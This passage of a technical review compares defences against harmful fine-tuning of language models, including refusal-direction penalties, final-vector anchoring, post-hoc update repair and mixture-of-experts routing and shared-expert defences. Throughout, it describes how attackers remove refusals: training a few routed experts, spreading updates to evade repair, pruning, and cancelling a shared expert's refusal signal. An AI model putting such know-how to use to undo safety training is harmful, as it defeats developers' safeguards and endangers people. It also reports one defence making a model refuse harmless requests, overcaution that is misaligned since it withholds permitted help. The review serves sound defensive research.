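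The theory also implies that SPF barely slows learning, by a factor of about 1.002 when 10 of 4,096 directions are removed. The proof assumes that the removed directions have no particular relation to the customer's gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that gradients from harmful data point strongly against the safety gradient, so the result holds at best for ordinary data. If it also held for harmful data, SPF would barely slow harmful fine-tuning.

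SPF has to run inside the training loop, so only a provider can impose it. The tests that Zhang and colleagues call adaptive use jailbreak prompts on the finished model. They didn't test SPF against an attacker who designs the training data to evade it.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect directions in the vector that passes between layers. They freeze the original model and train small modules that edit this vector, turning h into h̃ at chosen layers. From the original model they extract a few refusal directions per layer, where earlier work had used one, and they add a penalty to the loss:

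loss = task loss + λ × ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, so edits in other directions are not penalised. The defence also restricts which parameters can change, since the original matrices are fixed. It works only if the provider limits the customer to these modules.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench to 70.5% with ordinary LoRA and to 0.85% with RefusalGuard. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 69.0% and 1.25%. A model trained with the same type of module but without the penalty also lost its refusals quickly, so the penalty contributes to the protection.

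Asif and Amiri's harm scores suggest a less complete success. On the same AdvBench test, the protected Llama model had a reported refusal rate of 99.15%, but 21% of its replies received the highest harmfulness rating or close to it, and these figures can't both be right. The average harm score, 1.85 out of 5, is almost exactly what 21% fives and 79% ones would give, so the harm scores are at least consistent with each other. By that measure, RefusalGuard reduced the share of the most harmful replies from 67% to 21%, a large improvement but far from the near-perfect protection that the ASR suggests. The protected model also solved fewer GSM8K problems after the same ten examples, 67.0% compared with 76.0% for the LoRA version.

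### Freezing in different coordinates

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* returns to freezing parameters, but first describes the weights with a different set of parameters. In the toy model, this would mean describing the weights by their sum and difference instead of by a and b, and then freezing the sum.

For a real matrix W, the method (WSR-Tune) runs harmful requests with refusals through the model and collects the inputs that reach W, as the columns of a matrix H. Decomposing HHᵀ gives a set of perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly these examples use them. With those directions as the columns of U, the matrix becomes

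W̃ = WU

Each entry of W̃ is a weighted combination of a whole row of W. WSR-Tune scores every entry by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, freezes the highest-scoring ones, and trains the rest, keeping the coordinates fixed throughout.

The researchers compared this with freezing in the original coordinates on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on an ordinary task and averaged the ASR over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

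| Frozen | Average ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the entries of W̃ | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of the entries in the new coordinates protects the model better than freezing half of the weights in the old ones. Again, whoever runs the fine-tuning has to apply the method. The comparison concerns accidental damage, and Li and colleagues had already seen good results in that setting from freezing bands of layers. An attacker training on harmful data would still be free to change the other 90% of the entries, which leaves many ways to undo the safety training.

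### Do safety and ordinary learning use different directions?

These methods work best if ordinary learning doesn't need the directions that safety occupies. But according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) found that safety is closely entangled with general learning, and that the directions related to safety and to usefulness overlap substantially in both weights and activations.

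This is compatible with ten directions holding most of the safety gradient, because directions that matter a great deal for refusal can also matter for maths. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this overlap. Gradients from harmless maths and coding data mostly pointed against the safety gradient, which couldn't happen if the two kinds of learning used separate directions. Maths accuracy also dropped noticeably when they raised k from 10 to 100 or 1,000.

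A useful compromise is still possible despite the overlap, since SPF with k at 10 or 20 barely reduced performance on the tasks tested. But the overlap means a provider can't simply protect more directions to be safe. WSR-Tune may face the same limit, because the input directions most active on harmful requests are probably active on most other text too.

### Stress tests of three kinds of limit

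*Safety Anchor* tests whether a model can lose its safety while some measure of change stays small. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and measured what share of its replies to 1,000 harmful requests a moderation model labelled harmful.

In the first test, they trained on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the original ones. In another, they put the penalty on the distance between the two models' internal vectors, at every layer:

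| What the penalty held down | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 0.90, with 8% harmful replies (step 60) | 0.88, with 73% (step 600) |
| Average distance between internal vectors | about 35, with 12% harmful replies (step 120) | about 35, with 59% (step 480) |

In both tests, harmful replies became common while the measured distance hardly changed. Ordinary training on 500 harmless examples, without any penalty, moved the weights more than twice as far from their starting point. A distance limit tight enough to stop the attack would therefore also prevent a lot of legitimate training.

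Some defences try to identify and suppress the directions in which harmful training moves the weights, which can work only if such directions are rare. The researchers tested this by training rank-1 adapters, ΔW = BAᵀ, with the vector A drawn at random and frozen so that training could change only B. All eight attacks, each with a different random A, succeeded with more than 65% harmful replies, and the resulting updates were nearly at right angles to one another (cosine similarity below 0.01).

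A random A does not block the attack at the start. If G is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is GA, which is zero only if G maps A to zero. A random vector has zero probability of meeting that condition. This argument guarantees only that the first small step helps the attacker. The eight runs are the evidence that the full attack succeeds.

The distance tests undermine defences such as Lisa, which limits how far the weights move, and Vaccine, which prepares a model to resist shifts in its internal vectors. They don't bear directly on SPF or RefusalGuard, because an overall distance treats all directions alike and those methods single out a few. The random-direction test is more relevant, but it was run without a defence. Fixing A determines only which input direction the update responds to, so B could still write along any output direction,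 including the ones SPF would have removed. Harmful directions are plentiful, so a defence that suppresses a fixed list of them looks hopeless. Nobody has run these tests on SPF, so it isn't known whether an attacker can also get around a defence that measures the directions again at each step.

### Holding the final vector in place

*Safety Anchor* proposes to stop constraining the inside of the network and to constrain its last vector instead. The output matrix scores a token t by multiplying the final vector, h, by that token's own vector:

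score(t) = h · w(t)

However the attacker rearranges the earlier layers, a harmful answer needs a final vector that gives high scores to its opening tokens. The researchers call this point a geometric bottleneck. Their method, safety bottleneck regularization (SBR), records the original model's final vector for a few harmful requests, called anchors, at the position where the answer is about to begin. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded vectors:

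loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h(now) − h(original)‖² over the anchors

The main experiments used eight anchors. The training data mixed 10% harmful examples with an ordinary task, usually 1,000 examples in all, for 20 passes. Averaged over four tasks, the results on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Defence | What it limits | Harmful replies | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Shifts in internal vectors | 62.5% | 73.3 |
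| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| Lisa | Distance between weights | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Changes to the first tokens of an answer | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| SBR | The final vector on the anchors | 5.7% | 78.2 |

When 30% of the training data was harmful, the share of harmful replies stayed between 6% and 11% on Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. A single anchor was enough to reduce it from 67.8% to about 6%. The researchers attribute this to the final vectors for different harmful requests lying close together, so that holding one point in place also holds its neighbours. The average distance from one anchor, a question about bomb-making, was about 2.5 for harmful requests and about 6.8 for harmless ones.

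The most informative experiment moved the penalty to other layers. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of replies were harmful. That share fell gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. This fits what Lee and colleagues found when they froze layers: training can use any trainable layers above the protected point to restore the harmful answers.

SBR closes that route, but only if the token vectors w(t) stay fixed, so the provider must keep the customer from training the output matrix. The penalty also applies only where the answer begins, and someone who could supply the answer's first words would start beyond that point. *Safety Anchor* says that SBR doesn't directly prevent jailbreaks of the finished model. Like SPF, SBR works only if a provider runs the training. None of the attackers in the tests adapted their training to SBR.

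### Repairing the update afterwards

A provider that didn't interfere with training can still edit the result. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the original model's refusal direction r back into the fine-tuned weights:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ ΠW

Π keeps the output directions that are most active on harmful requests, so the edit should have little effect on other inputs. The method is intended for models that lost some safety through training on harmless data. On a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a simpler form without Π cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. That model still refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so there was little safety to restore.

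Restoring the refusal direction alone doesn't seem to be enough to repair a model after a deliberate attack. When Lee and colleagues added it back to the internal vectors of an attacked Llama-3.1-8B, refusal recovered to at most 37%, compared with 92% originally. One setting brought Qwen2.5-14B back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.

Subtraction worked better. The provider has both the original and the fine-tuned weights, so it can compute the update to each matrix, decompose it, and remove the two terms with the largest singular values. This works if those two terms contain most of the harm. Suppose an update has singular values 3, 2, 1 and 1. Its energy, the sum of their squares, is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15, and removing the top two terms takes away 13 of that, or 87%. If the singular values are instead 2, 2, 2 and 2, the energy is 16 and removing two terms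 takes away only 8, or 50%.

Ordinary attacks resemble the first case. Lee and colleagues reused the short, attention-only attack from their freezing experiments, with 5 to 100 harmful examples. Removing the top two terms restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on all four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The repaired models hardly ever refused harmless requests. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%, but random directions also contain less energy, so the top two may matter only because they are large.

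The repair works less well when the attack trains more matrices or runs for longer, even if the attacker isn't trying to defeat it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in the standard setting. Recovery fell to 74% when the attacker also trained the feed-forward matrices, and to 35% with eight training passes instead of three.

This decline occurred even though the top two terms' share of the energy rose from 50% to 60% between one pass and eight, which should have made the repair work better. Over the same passes, the whole update grew to more than three times its size, and the part left after the repair grew about threefold. That remaining part was evidently enough to suppress refusal.

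Lee and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the repair and trains the model so that the update spreads evenly over all the adapter's directions. With 16 directions, a perfectly even update would have 12.5% of its energy in the top two. The attacker reduced that share to 15%. Removing the top two directions then restored no refusals, and 94% to 98% of replies remained unsafe.

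They ran a Safe LoRA-style projection against the same attacks, together with a control that merely shrank each update to the size the projection had left. A second adaptive attacker, who trained the update to do without its two largest directions, is in the last row:

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples | Energy in top two terms | Refusal after removing them | Refusal after projection | Refusal after shrinking |
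|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all matrices, five passes | 60–61% | 26–66% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Spread evenly | 15% | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Trained to do without the top two | 41% | 72–94% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Projection defends against the ordinary attack better than shrinking the update does, so the safety subspace helps despite the gap in its logic. Projection does no better than shrinking against the two adaptive attacks, whose updates were less than half as large as the ordinary attack's and therefore easy to make harmless by shrinking. Both adaptive attacks were trying to defeat a different repair, so these results don't show that projection withstands adaptive attacks in general.

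The projection in that table also applies to every matrix and leaves only 8% to 17% of the update's size, which would presumably remove much of what an honest customer had paid for. Refusal after the ordinary attack stayed at 0% to 4% when a threshold limited the projection to the matrices whose updates fitted the subspace worst.

Removing a few terms does less damage, but it still does some. On mixtures of ordinary and harmful data, removing four terms restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine runs. Lee and colleagues measured the damage from removing the smallest number of terms that worked in each run. The repaired models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the references.

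A provider could try to detect the updates that the repair can't fix. Lee and colleagues measured how evenly the energy was spread in 75 harmless adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, then set a detection threshold just below the most even of them. This test caught the evenly spread attack every time, and the attacker couldn't avoid it by spreading the update less. But it caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary attacks that trained more matrices or ran for longer, and their updates looked no different from those of honest customers.

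## In mixture-of-experts models, should a defence protect the shared experts, the routed experts or the router?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Routed experts run on the tokens for which a router selects them, and shared experts run on every token. For an incoming vector x, the layer computes

output = Σ gₛ(x) + Σ rₑ(x) fₑ(x)

The first sum is over the shared experts g and the second is over the routed experts f. The router computes the weights r by multiplying x by a matrix to get one score per routed expert. It then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

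Qwen1.5-MoE has 60 routed experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four of them per token, plus one large shared expert. *SafeStart* (2026) lists the model as having 14.3 billion parameters, of which 2.7 billion are active on any token. The router is small by comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash, the 320-billion-parameter model attacked in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, has 288 routed experts per layer and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so each router matrix has 4,096 × 288, or about 1.2 million, parameters.

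A developer could therefore try to protect the router, some routed experts or the shared experts. Some MoE models, such as Mixtral, have no shared experts, which leaves the first two.

### Does refusal depend on which experts run?

Suppose one routed expert makes the model more likely to refuse. Fine-tuning could retrain that expert, or it could leave the expert unchanged and alter the routing so that harmful requests go to other experts.

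Changing the routing weakens refusal. SAFEx and SteerMoE, two earlier attacks, switch particular experts on or off while the model runs, without changing any weights. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on five MoE models. The average share of harmful replies rose from 3.1% to 28.9% with SAFEx and 47.1% with SteerMoE, but when only coherent, specific answers were counted, the rates were 6.6% and 12.9%. Forcing tokens through the wrong experts evidently damages the answers as well as the refusals. Safety can also weaken without an attacker, because operators sometimes run fewer experts per token to save time. *SafeStart* treats this loss of safety as an overlooked drawback.

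But the router doesn't seem to sort requests into ones to refuse and ones to answer. Zhang and colleagues fed models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight most-used experts per layer. On average, 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight were the same, depending on the model. Two different harmful requests, both refused, shared only 5.3 to 6.7. Topic made a much larger difference than refusal. Adding a refusal instruction to a coding task left 7.0 of the eight experts unchanged, while a coding task and a translation task that both had the instruction shared 2.9.

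The experts that help a model answer chemistry questions may also help it refuse dangerous ones. A defence that guards only the router would then protect the selection of those experts but not their weights.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured how much of the refusal signal comes from individual experts in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE. They subtracted a refusal direction from the models' internal vectors, much as Arditi and colleagues did in ordinary models. A direction computed from a whole layer's output made the models answer 65% to 95% of harmful requests. A direction computed from a single expert's output achieved 78% of that effect on average when the researchers chose the best layer and token position for it, and 54% when they used the same ones as for the whole layer. The router favours some experts for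 harmful requests, and other researchers call these safety experts, but this preference was a poor predictor of which experts' directions worked.

One expert can thus supply a lot of the signal, but attention and earlier layers supply some too. The edits to GLM-5.3-Flash, which removed the refusal direction from one or more groups of weights, point the same way. Arranged by what the researchers left alone, the results are:

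| Weights left unedited | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 94.9% |
| Routed experts only | 88.3% |
| Attention only | 65.4% |
| Shared experts and three ordinary feed-forward blocks only | 40.8% |
| None of these groups | 17.3% |

Leaving the routed experts unedited preserves most refusals, far more than leaving the shared experts unedited does. The comparison is uneven because the routed group has 12,096 output matrices and the shared group has 45. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* warns against using these figures to locate refusal in the model. The figures also come from a fixed edit, whereas training can adjust whatever it is allowed to change.

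### Changing five to eight experts

Zhang and colleagues tested training directly. Their attack, RASET, changed only five to eight routed experts in the whole model. The router, the shared components and all other experts stayed frozen. They used 250 harmful and 250 ordinary examples and tested the models on harmful requests from two other benchmarks:

| Model | Experts changed | Share of parameters | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Coherent, specific harmful replies after |
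|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.28% | 2.0% | 92.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.12% | 2.0% | 94.0% | 71.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 | 0.55% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0.95% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 39.5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 5 | 0.94% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 29.5% |

For a defender, this attack is a test of freezing more than 99% of the model, and freezing that much fails to protect any of the models. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they left one or two layers of an ordinary model open to training. The attacked models remained usable, although their average score on a general knowledge test fell from 69.9% to 62.4%.

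An attack's success depends on which experts the attacker can change. After training on five randomly chosen experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave coherent, specific harmful replies 8.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% after training on the selected five. A provider that let customers train only a few experts that it chose might therefore be fairly safe. The evidence for that is weak, however, because training the random experts also cut the model's knowledge score from 58.3% to 35.3%, and a damaged model gives fewer coherent answers of any kind.

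Zhang and colleagues' description of the routing as largely preserved after the attack is accurate for ordinary tasks, where about seven of the top eight experts stayed the same. On harmful requests, 5.7 of the eight stayed the same, about as many as two different harmful requests shared in their earlier test. Training an expert changes the inputs to later routers, so some routing can shift even when the attacker doesn't change the routers.

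### Keeping harmful requests on their original route

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a defence called SafeMoE in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. It is based on the opposite view, that fine-tuning breaks refusal by sending harmful requests to the wrong experts. They fine-tuned three MoE models and found that routing on harmful requests drifted further from the original as training went on, even with harmless data. Models with more drift also gave more harmful replies. Preventing the drift gives better evidence that it causes those replies than this correlation does, because longer training also changes almost everything else in the model.

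SafeMoE adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

routing loss = average of KL(p(original) ‖ p(now)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p(original) and p(now) are the router's weights over all the experts in a layer, before it discards the smaller weights. The average is over every layer and the last token of each of 100 harmful instructions. The loss is zero if the weights haven't changed. If a router with two experts originally gave them 0.8 and 0.2 and now gives them 0.5 each, the loss is 0.19. A temperature setting can concentrate the penalty on the experts with the highest weights.

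To save time, training alternates between the customer's data and this penalty, by default applying the penalty once per pass over the data. It added about 2% to the training time. Kim and colleagues attacked the first three models below with 500 harmful examples mixed into 5,000 dialogue summaries, and the other five with 500 harmful examples and nothing else:

| Model | Unsafe replies without a defence | Unsafe replies with SafeMoE |
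|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 78% | 8% |

These results are very good, given that layer freezing had failed at much lower doses. The weakest result was on OLMoE with database queries as the ordinary task, where SafeMoE reduced unsafe replies from 64% to 17%. These tests used LoRA. Under full fine-tuning on the summaries, SafeMoE reduced OLMoE's unsafe replies from 58% to 2%, and the model learned the task as well as it did without the defence.

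A penalty on routing stopped full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning could in principle leave the routing alone and retrain the experts, as RASET does. One likely reason is that the penalty constrains more than the router. Each router takes as input the vector produced by all the earlier layers, so its scores can stay the same only if the relevant parts of that vector do, or if the router changes to compensate. A penalty at every layer therefore also restrains the attention matrices and experts that come before each router. It partly resembles the penalties on internal vectors in the previous section, but it measures changes in those vectors by their effect on the router's scores.

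Zhang and colleagues ran the RASET attack with SafeMoE's penalty in place. The penalty reduced the share of coherent, specific harmful replies from 61.5% to 44.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 71.5% to 53.5% on Qwen3 and from 50.5% to 40.5% on OLMoE. It kept harmful requests going to the usual experts, but the attacker had retrained some of those experts.

That test combines two threat models that don't normally occur together, because SafeMoE needs a provider to run the training and RASET needs an attacker who can choose which experts to train. The result shows that keeping the routing close to the original isn't enough to preserve refusal, but not that a customer could get past SafeMoE on a fine-tuning service.

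### Repairing routed experts, then the router

Routing can also make safety training look better than it is. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained every parameter of OLMoE to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. The model learned to refuse almost all of them. They then made it use the original model's routing while it read each prompt:

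| Jailbreak | Original model | Full safety training | Full training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

(The figures are shares of harmless replies, so higher is better.)

Restoring the original routing removed much of the fully trained model's safety. Training had partly worked by teaching the model to send jailbreaks to experts that already refused them, without correcting the experts that had complied. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut.

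This may explain part of the disagreement between Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. How much refusal depends on routing varies with how the developer trained the model and isn't fixed by the MoE design. Kim and colleagues' penalty should matter most for a model that learned the shortcut.

RASA, the alternative that Liang and colleagues propose, trains in two alternating stages. It first picks the experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, about 10% to 15% of the experts. With the router frozen, it trains only those experts to refuse:

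expert loss = −Σ log p(next token of the refusal)

It then freezes the experts and trains the router so that jailbreaks take the same route as the plain requests, which the model already refuses:

router loss = average over layers of KL(p(plain requests) ‖ p(jailbreaks))

RASA uses the same form as SafeMoE, but it compares two versions of a request in the same model, while SafeMoE compares one request before and after fine-tuning.

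Two further tests on OLMoE show how much of the improvement comes from the selected experts. Returning only those experts to their original weights reduced harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of random experts left the rate at 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised its rate of harmless replies from 10% to 74%. The repaired model also resisted most attempts by an attacker who knew about the defence and searched for text that would steer requests away from the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against full safety training and 85% against the original model.

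RASA made Qwen3-30B-A3B somewhat too cautious. After training on all three kinds of jailbreak, it refused 24% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 5%.

All of these attackers could write prompts but not change weights. However, restoring about a tenth of the experts undid most of the repair, with everything else as RASA left it. A fine-tuning attacker who can train those experts might therefore find a setting with the same effect, though Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

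(*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes something different, which is to move hazardous knowledge into extra experts that a developer can then remove.)

### Training only the shared experts

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAL* that a defence should protect the shared experts because they run regardless of what the router does. An attacker can't stop them from running by confusing the router or deleting routed experts. Meng and colleagues favour the shared experts even though, in the four models they examined, safety-related neurons were only 0.63 to 0.89 times as common there as in routed experts.

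SEAL attaches rank-64 LoRA adapters to the three matrices of each shared expert and freezes everything else. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the vectors entering the shared expert have 2,048 numbers and the expert's inner layer has 5,632, so the adapters hold

24 layers × 3 matrices × 64 × (2,048 + 5,632) = 35.4 million parameters

That is 0.25% of the model. The share is 0.22% for DeepSeekMoE-16B, 0.11% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.06% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

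The developer trains the adapters before release with direct preference optimization, on 41,251 requests that each have a safer answer y⁺ and a less safe answer y⁻. For each one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

where p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability with the adapters switched off, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the safer answer more strongly than it did at the start.

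SEAL++ adds a second term that discourages the adapters from overwriting safety features the shared experts already have:

loss = preference loss + 0.1 × average of ‖BA(I − C)‖²

BA is the adapter's change to a matrix, and I − C keeps only the part of that change that affects the protected features. Meng and colleagues define those features as a set of neurons in one place and as a 32-dimensional subspace in another. This uses the same idea as the projection defences in the previous section, but it constrains the developer's safety training, and an attacker who later fine-tunes the model can leave the constraint out.

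On plain harmful requests, SEAL reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 27.5% to 15.6% on Qwen1.5, from 61.3% to 8.5% on DeepSeek, from 20.7% to 2.4% on GLM and from 5.8% to 1.1% on Qwen3.5. Average scores on five capability benchmarks fell by less than one point. The drop in ASR on DeepSeek could be so large largely because the released model refused so few requests.

Then they fine-tuned the whole model, shared experts included, for three passes over 300 harmful examples:

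| Model | ASR after attack, original | ASR after attack, SEAL | ASR after attack, SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 86.9% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 94.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8% | 48.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.2% | 47.1% | 33.8% |

The defended models did better in every case, but mostly not by enough to be useful in practice. Two of them still answered about three-quarters or more of the harmful requests, and even on GLM, where SEAL helped most, the attacked model answered almost half. SEAL++ did better than SEAL on two models and worse on the other two.

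It's also unclear how much of this modest benefit comes from training the shared experts in particular, because the defended models had received extra safety training and the originals hadn't. A fair test would apply the same training to a different part of the model, such as the routed experts, and then run the same attack. Meng and colleagues made that comparison for other attacks, but not for fine-tuning.

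### Shared and routed experts compared on Qwen1.5

For the comparison, Meng and colleagues used the same safety training on different experts of Qwen1.5-MoE. Three routed experts gave about the same number of trainable parameters as the shared expert, and ten gave four to five times as many. They then attacked the models by pruning, which here means setting to zero the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. They pruned the shared experts, the routed experts or both, and reported the most successful attack in each group. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests. All the defended versions here used the SEAL++ settings:

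| Experts given safety training | No pruning | Shared pruned | Routed pruned | Both pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 32.4% | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Three routed | 22.2% | 31.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Ten routed | 18.8% | 26.8% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 10.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Shared and ten routed | 8.9% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

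Training the shared experts beats training the routed ones in every column, even with far fewer trained parameters. A second training method, which learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, gave a similar result, with 11.7% for the shared experts and 24.6% for a matched number of routed parameters. Training both kinds works best. Three routed experts are enough, since ten do no better. The combined version trains about twice as many parameters as the shared-only one, which could explain part of its lead.

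In the last column, the undefended model's ASR fell slightly, from 27.5% to 26.3%, when Meng and colleagues pruned both kinds of expert, although pruning only the routed experts had raised it to 39.4%. They count unclear and off-topic replies as failed attacks, so heavy pruning may have lowered the ASR by making some answers useless.

In their abstract, Meng and colleagues attribute the 4.8% to combining SEAL with a router-level defence. But in the experiment that produced this figure, they trained three routed experts and used no defence on the router, and in their discussion they leave such combinations to future work.

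With jailbreaks, the advantage of shared experts is smaller and partly disappears:

| Experts given safety training | No pruning | Shared pruned | Routed pruned | Both pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 67.8% | 67.1% | 54.1% |
| Three routed | 66.0% | 65.4% | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Ten routed | 63.7% | 63.7% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| Shared | 56.5% | 58.8% | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| Shared and three routed | 61.8% | 63.2% | 60.9% | 48.1% |
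| Shared and ten routed | 62.8% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 49.9% |

When both kinds of expert are pruned, all five trained versions differ by at most two points. In the other columns, training the shared experts alone works best, and training routed experts as well makes the model worse. Meng and colleagues conclude that a good defence must train the shared experts. The results on plain requests support this conclusion for this model, but the jailbreak results with both kinds pruned don't.

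### When the defence makes a model easier to attack

Qwen3.5 behaved differently from Qwen1.5. This is the ASR on plain harmful requests after pruning of the routed experts alone, which is what an attacker who knew that SEAL had strengthened the shared experts might try:

| Model | Original | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 39.4% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 74.2% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
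| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.9% | 13.2% | 15.3% |

On the first three models, the strengthened shared experts made up for much of what pruning removed. On Qwen3.5, pruning the routed experts hardly affected the original model, but the defended model then answered more than twice as many harmful requests. Pruning both kinds of expert gave a similar reversal, from 7.5% to 13.6% with SEAL.

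Meng and colleagues suggest that most of Qwen3.5's safety is in the routed experts and that its shared expert is too small to replace them. The shared expert's inner layer has 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as in Qwen1.5. That would explain why SEAL helps less, but not why it makes the model worse. They propose that it does so because changing the shared experts also changes the input to later routers, which disturbs routing that had supported refusal. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

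The reversal also occurred on GLM. Under an attack that combined jailbreaks with pruning of routed experts, SEAL raised the ASR from 58.2% to 62.1% on GLM and from 38.2% to 49.1% on Qwen3.5. A developer would need to test each model under this kind of attack before using SEAL on it.

### Can trained routed experts cancel a shared expert?

SEAL's central argument is that a shared expert contributes to every token, so an attacker can't route around it. That is true, but the layer adds the experts' outputs, so other experts can counteract what the shared expert contributes.

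Suppose that a model refuses when a layer's output along some refusal direction is above 1. The shared expert contributes 2, and the router selects two routed experts, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, that contribute nothing in that direction. The total is 2 and the model refuses. Now an attacker trains the two routed experts to contribute −2 each:

2 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−2) = 0

The model answers even though the shared expert produced exactly the same output as before. The routed experts caused this, as weight b did in the earlier toy model, and attention matrices or later layers could do the same.

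Pruning is much less suited to this. Deleting a routed expert whose contribution is zero leaves the total at 2, and deleting one that supports refusal removes only that support. Pruning selected neurons can shift the balance further, by removing some that support refusal and leaving others that counteract it, but it can't create new opposing contributions as training can. A defence's success against pruning is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against fine-tuning, even when the pruning attacker knows which experts to avoid.

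RASET provides some evidence from a real model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Zhang and colleagues trained five of its routed experts and kept its shared experts frozen, yet the share of harmful replies rose from 2.0% to 92.5%. But the shared experts were those of the released model and had no training like SEAL's. Stronger shared experts might be harder to cancel.

Shared experts run on every token, which also has a drawback for the defender. Meng and colleagues found that routed experts received a weaker training signal than shared ones during safety training, and they offer this as a reason why training the shared experts worked better. Under full fine-tuning, every token of the attacker's examples also passes through the shared experts, so the attacker may be able to weaken them as easily as the defender strengthened them.

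Their experiments leave this question open because the pruning and fine-tuning attackers could change different things:

| Attacker in the SEAL tests | What the attacker could change | Did the attack take account of SEAL? |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of harmful requests or jailbreaks | No weights | No |
| Pruner | Neurons in the shared experts, the routed experts or both, by setting them to zero | Yes, in one version, by avoiding the strengthened experts |
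| Fine-tuner | The whole model, with 300 harmful examples | No |
| Fine-tuner who then prunes | The whole model, then neurons in either or both kinds of expert | Only in the choice of what to prune |

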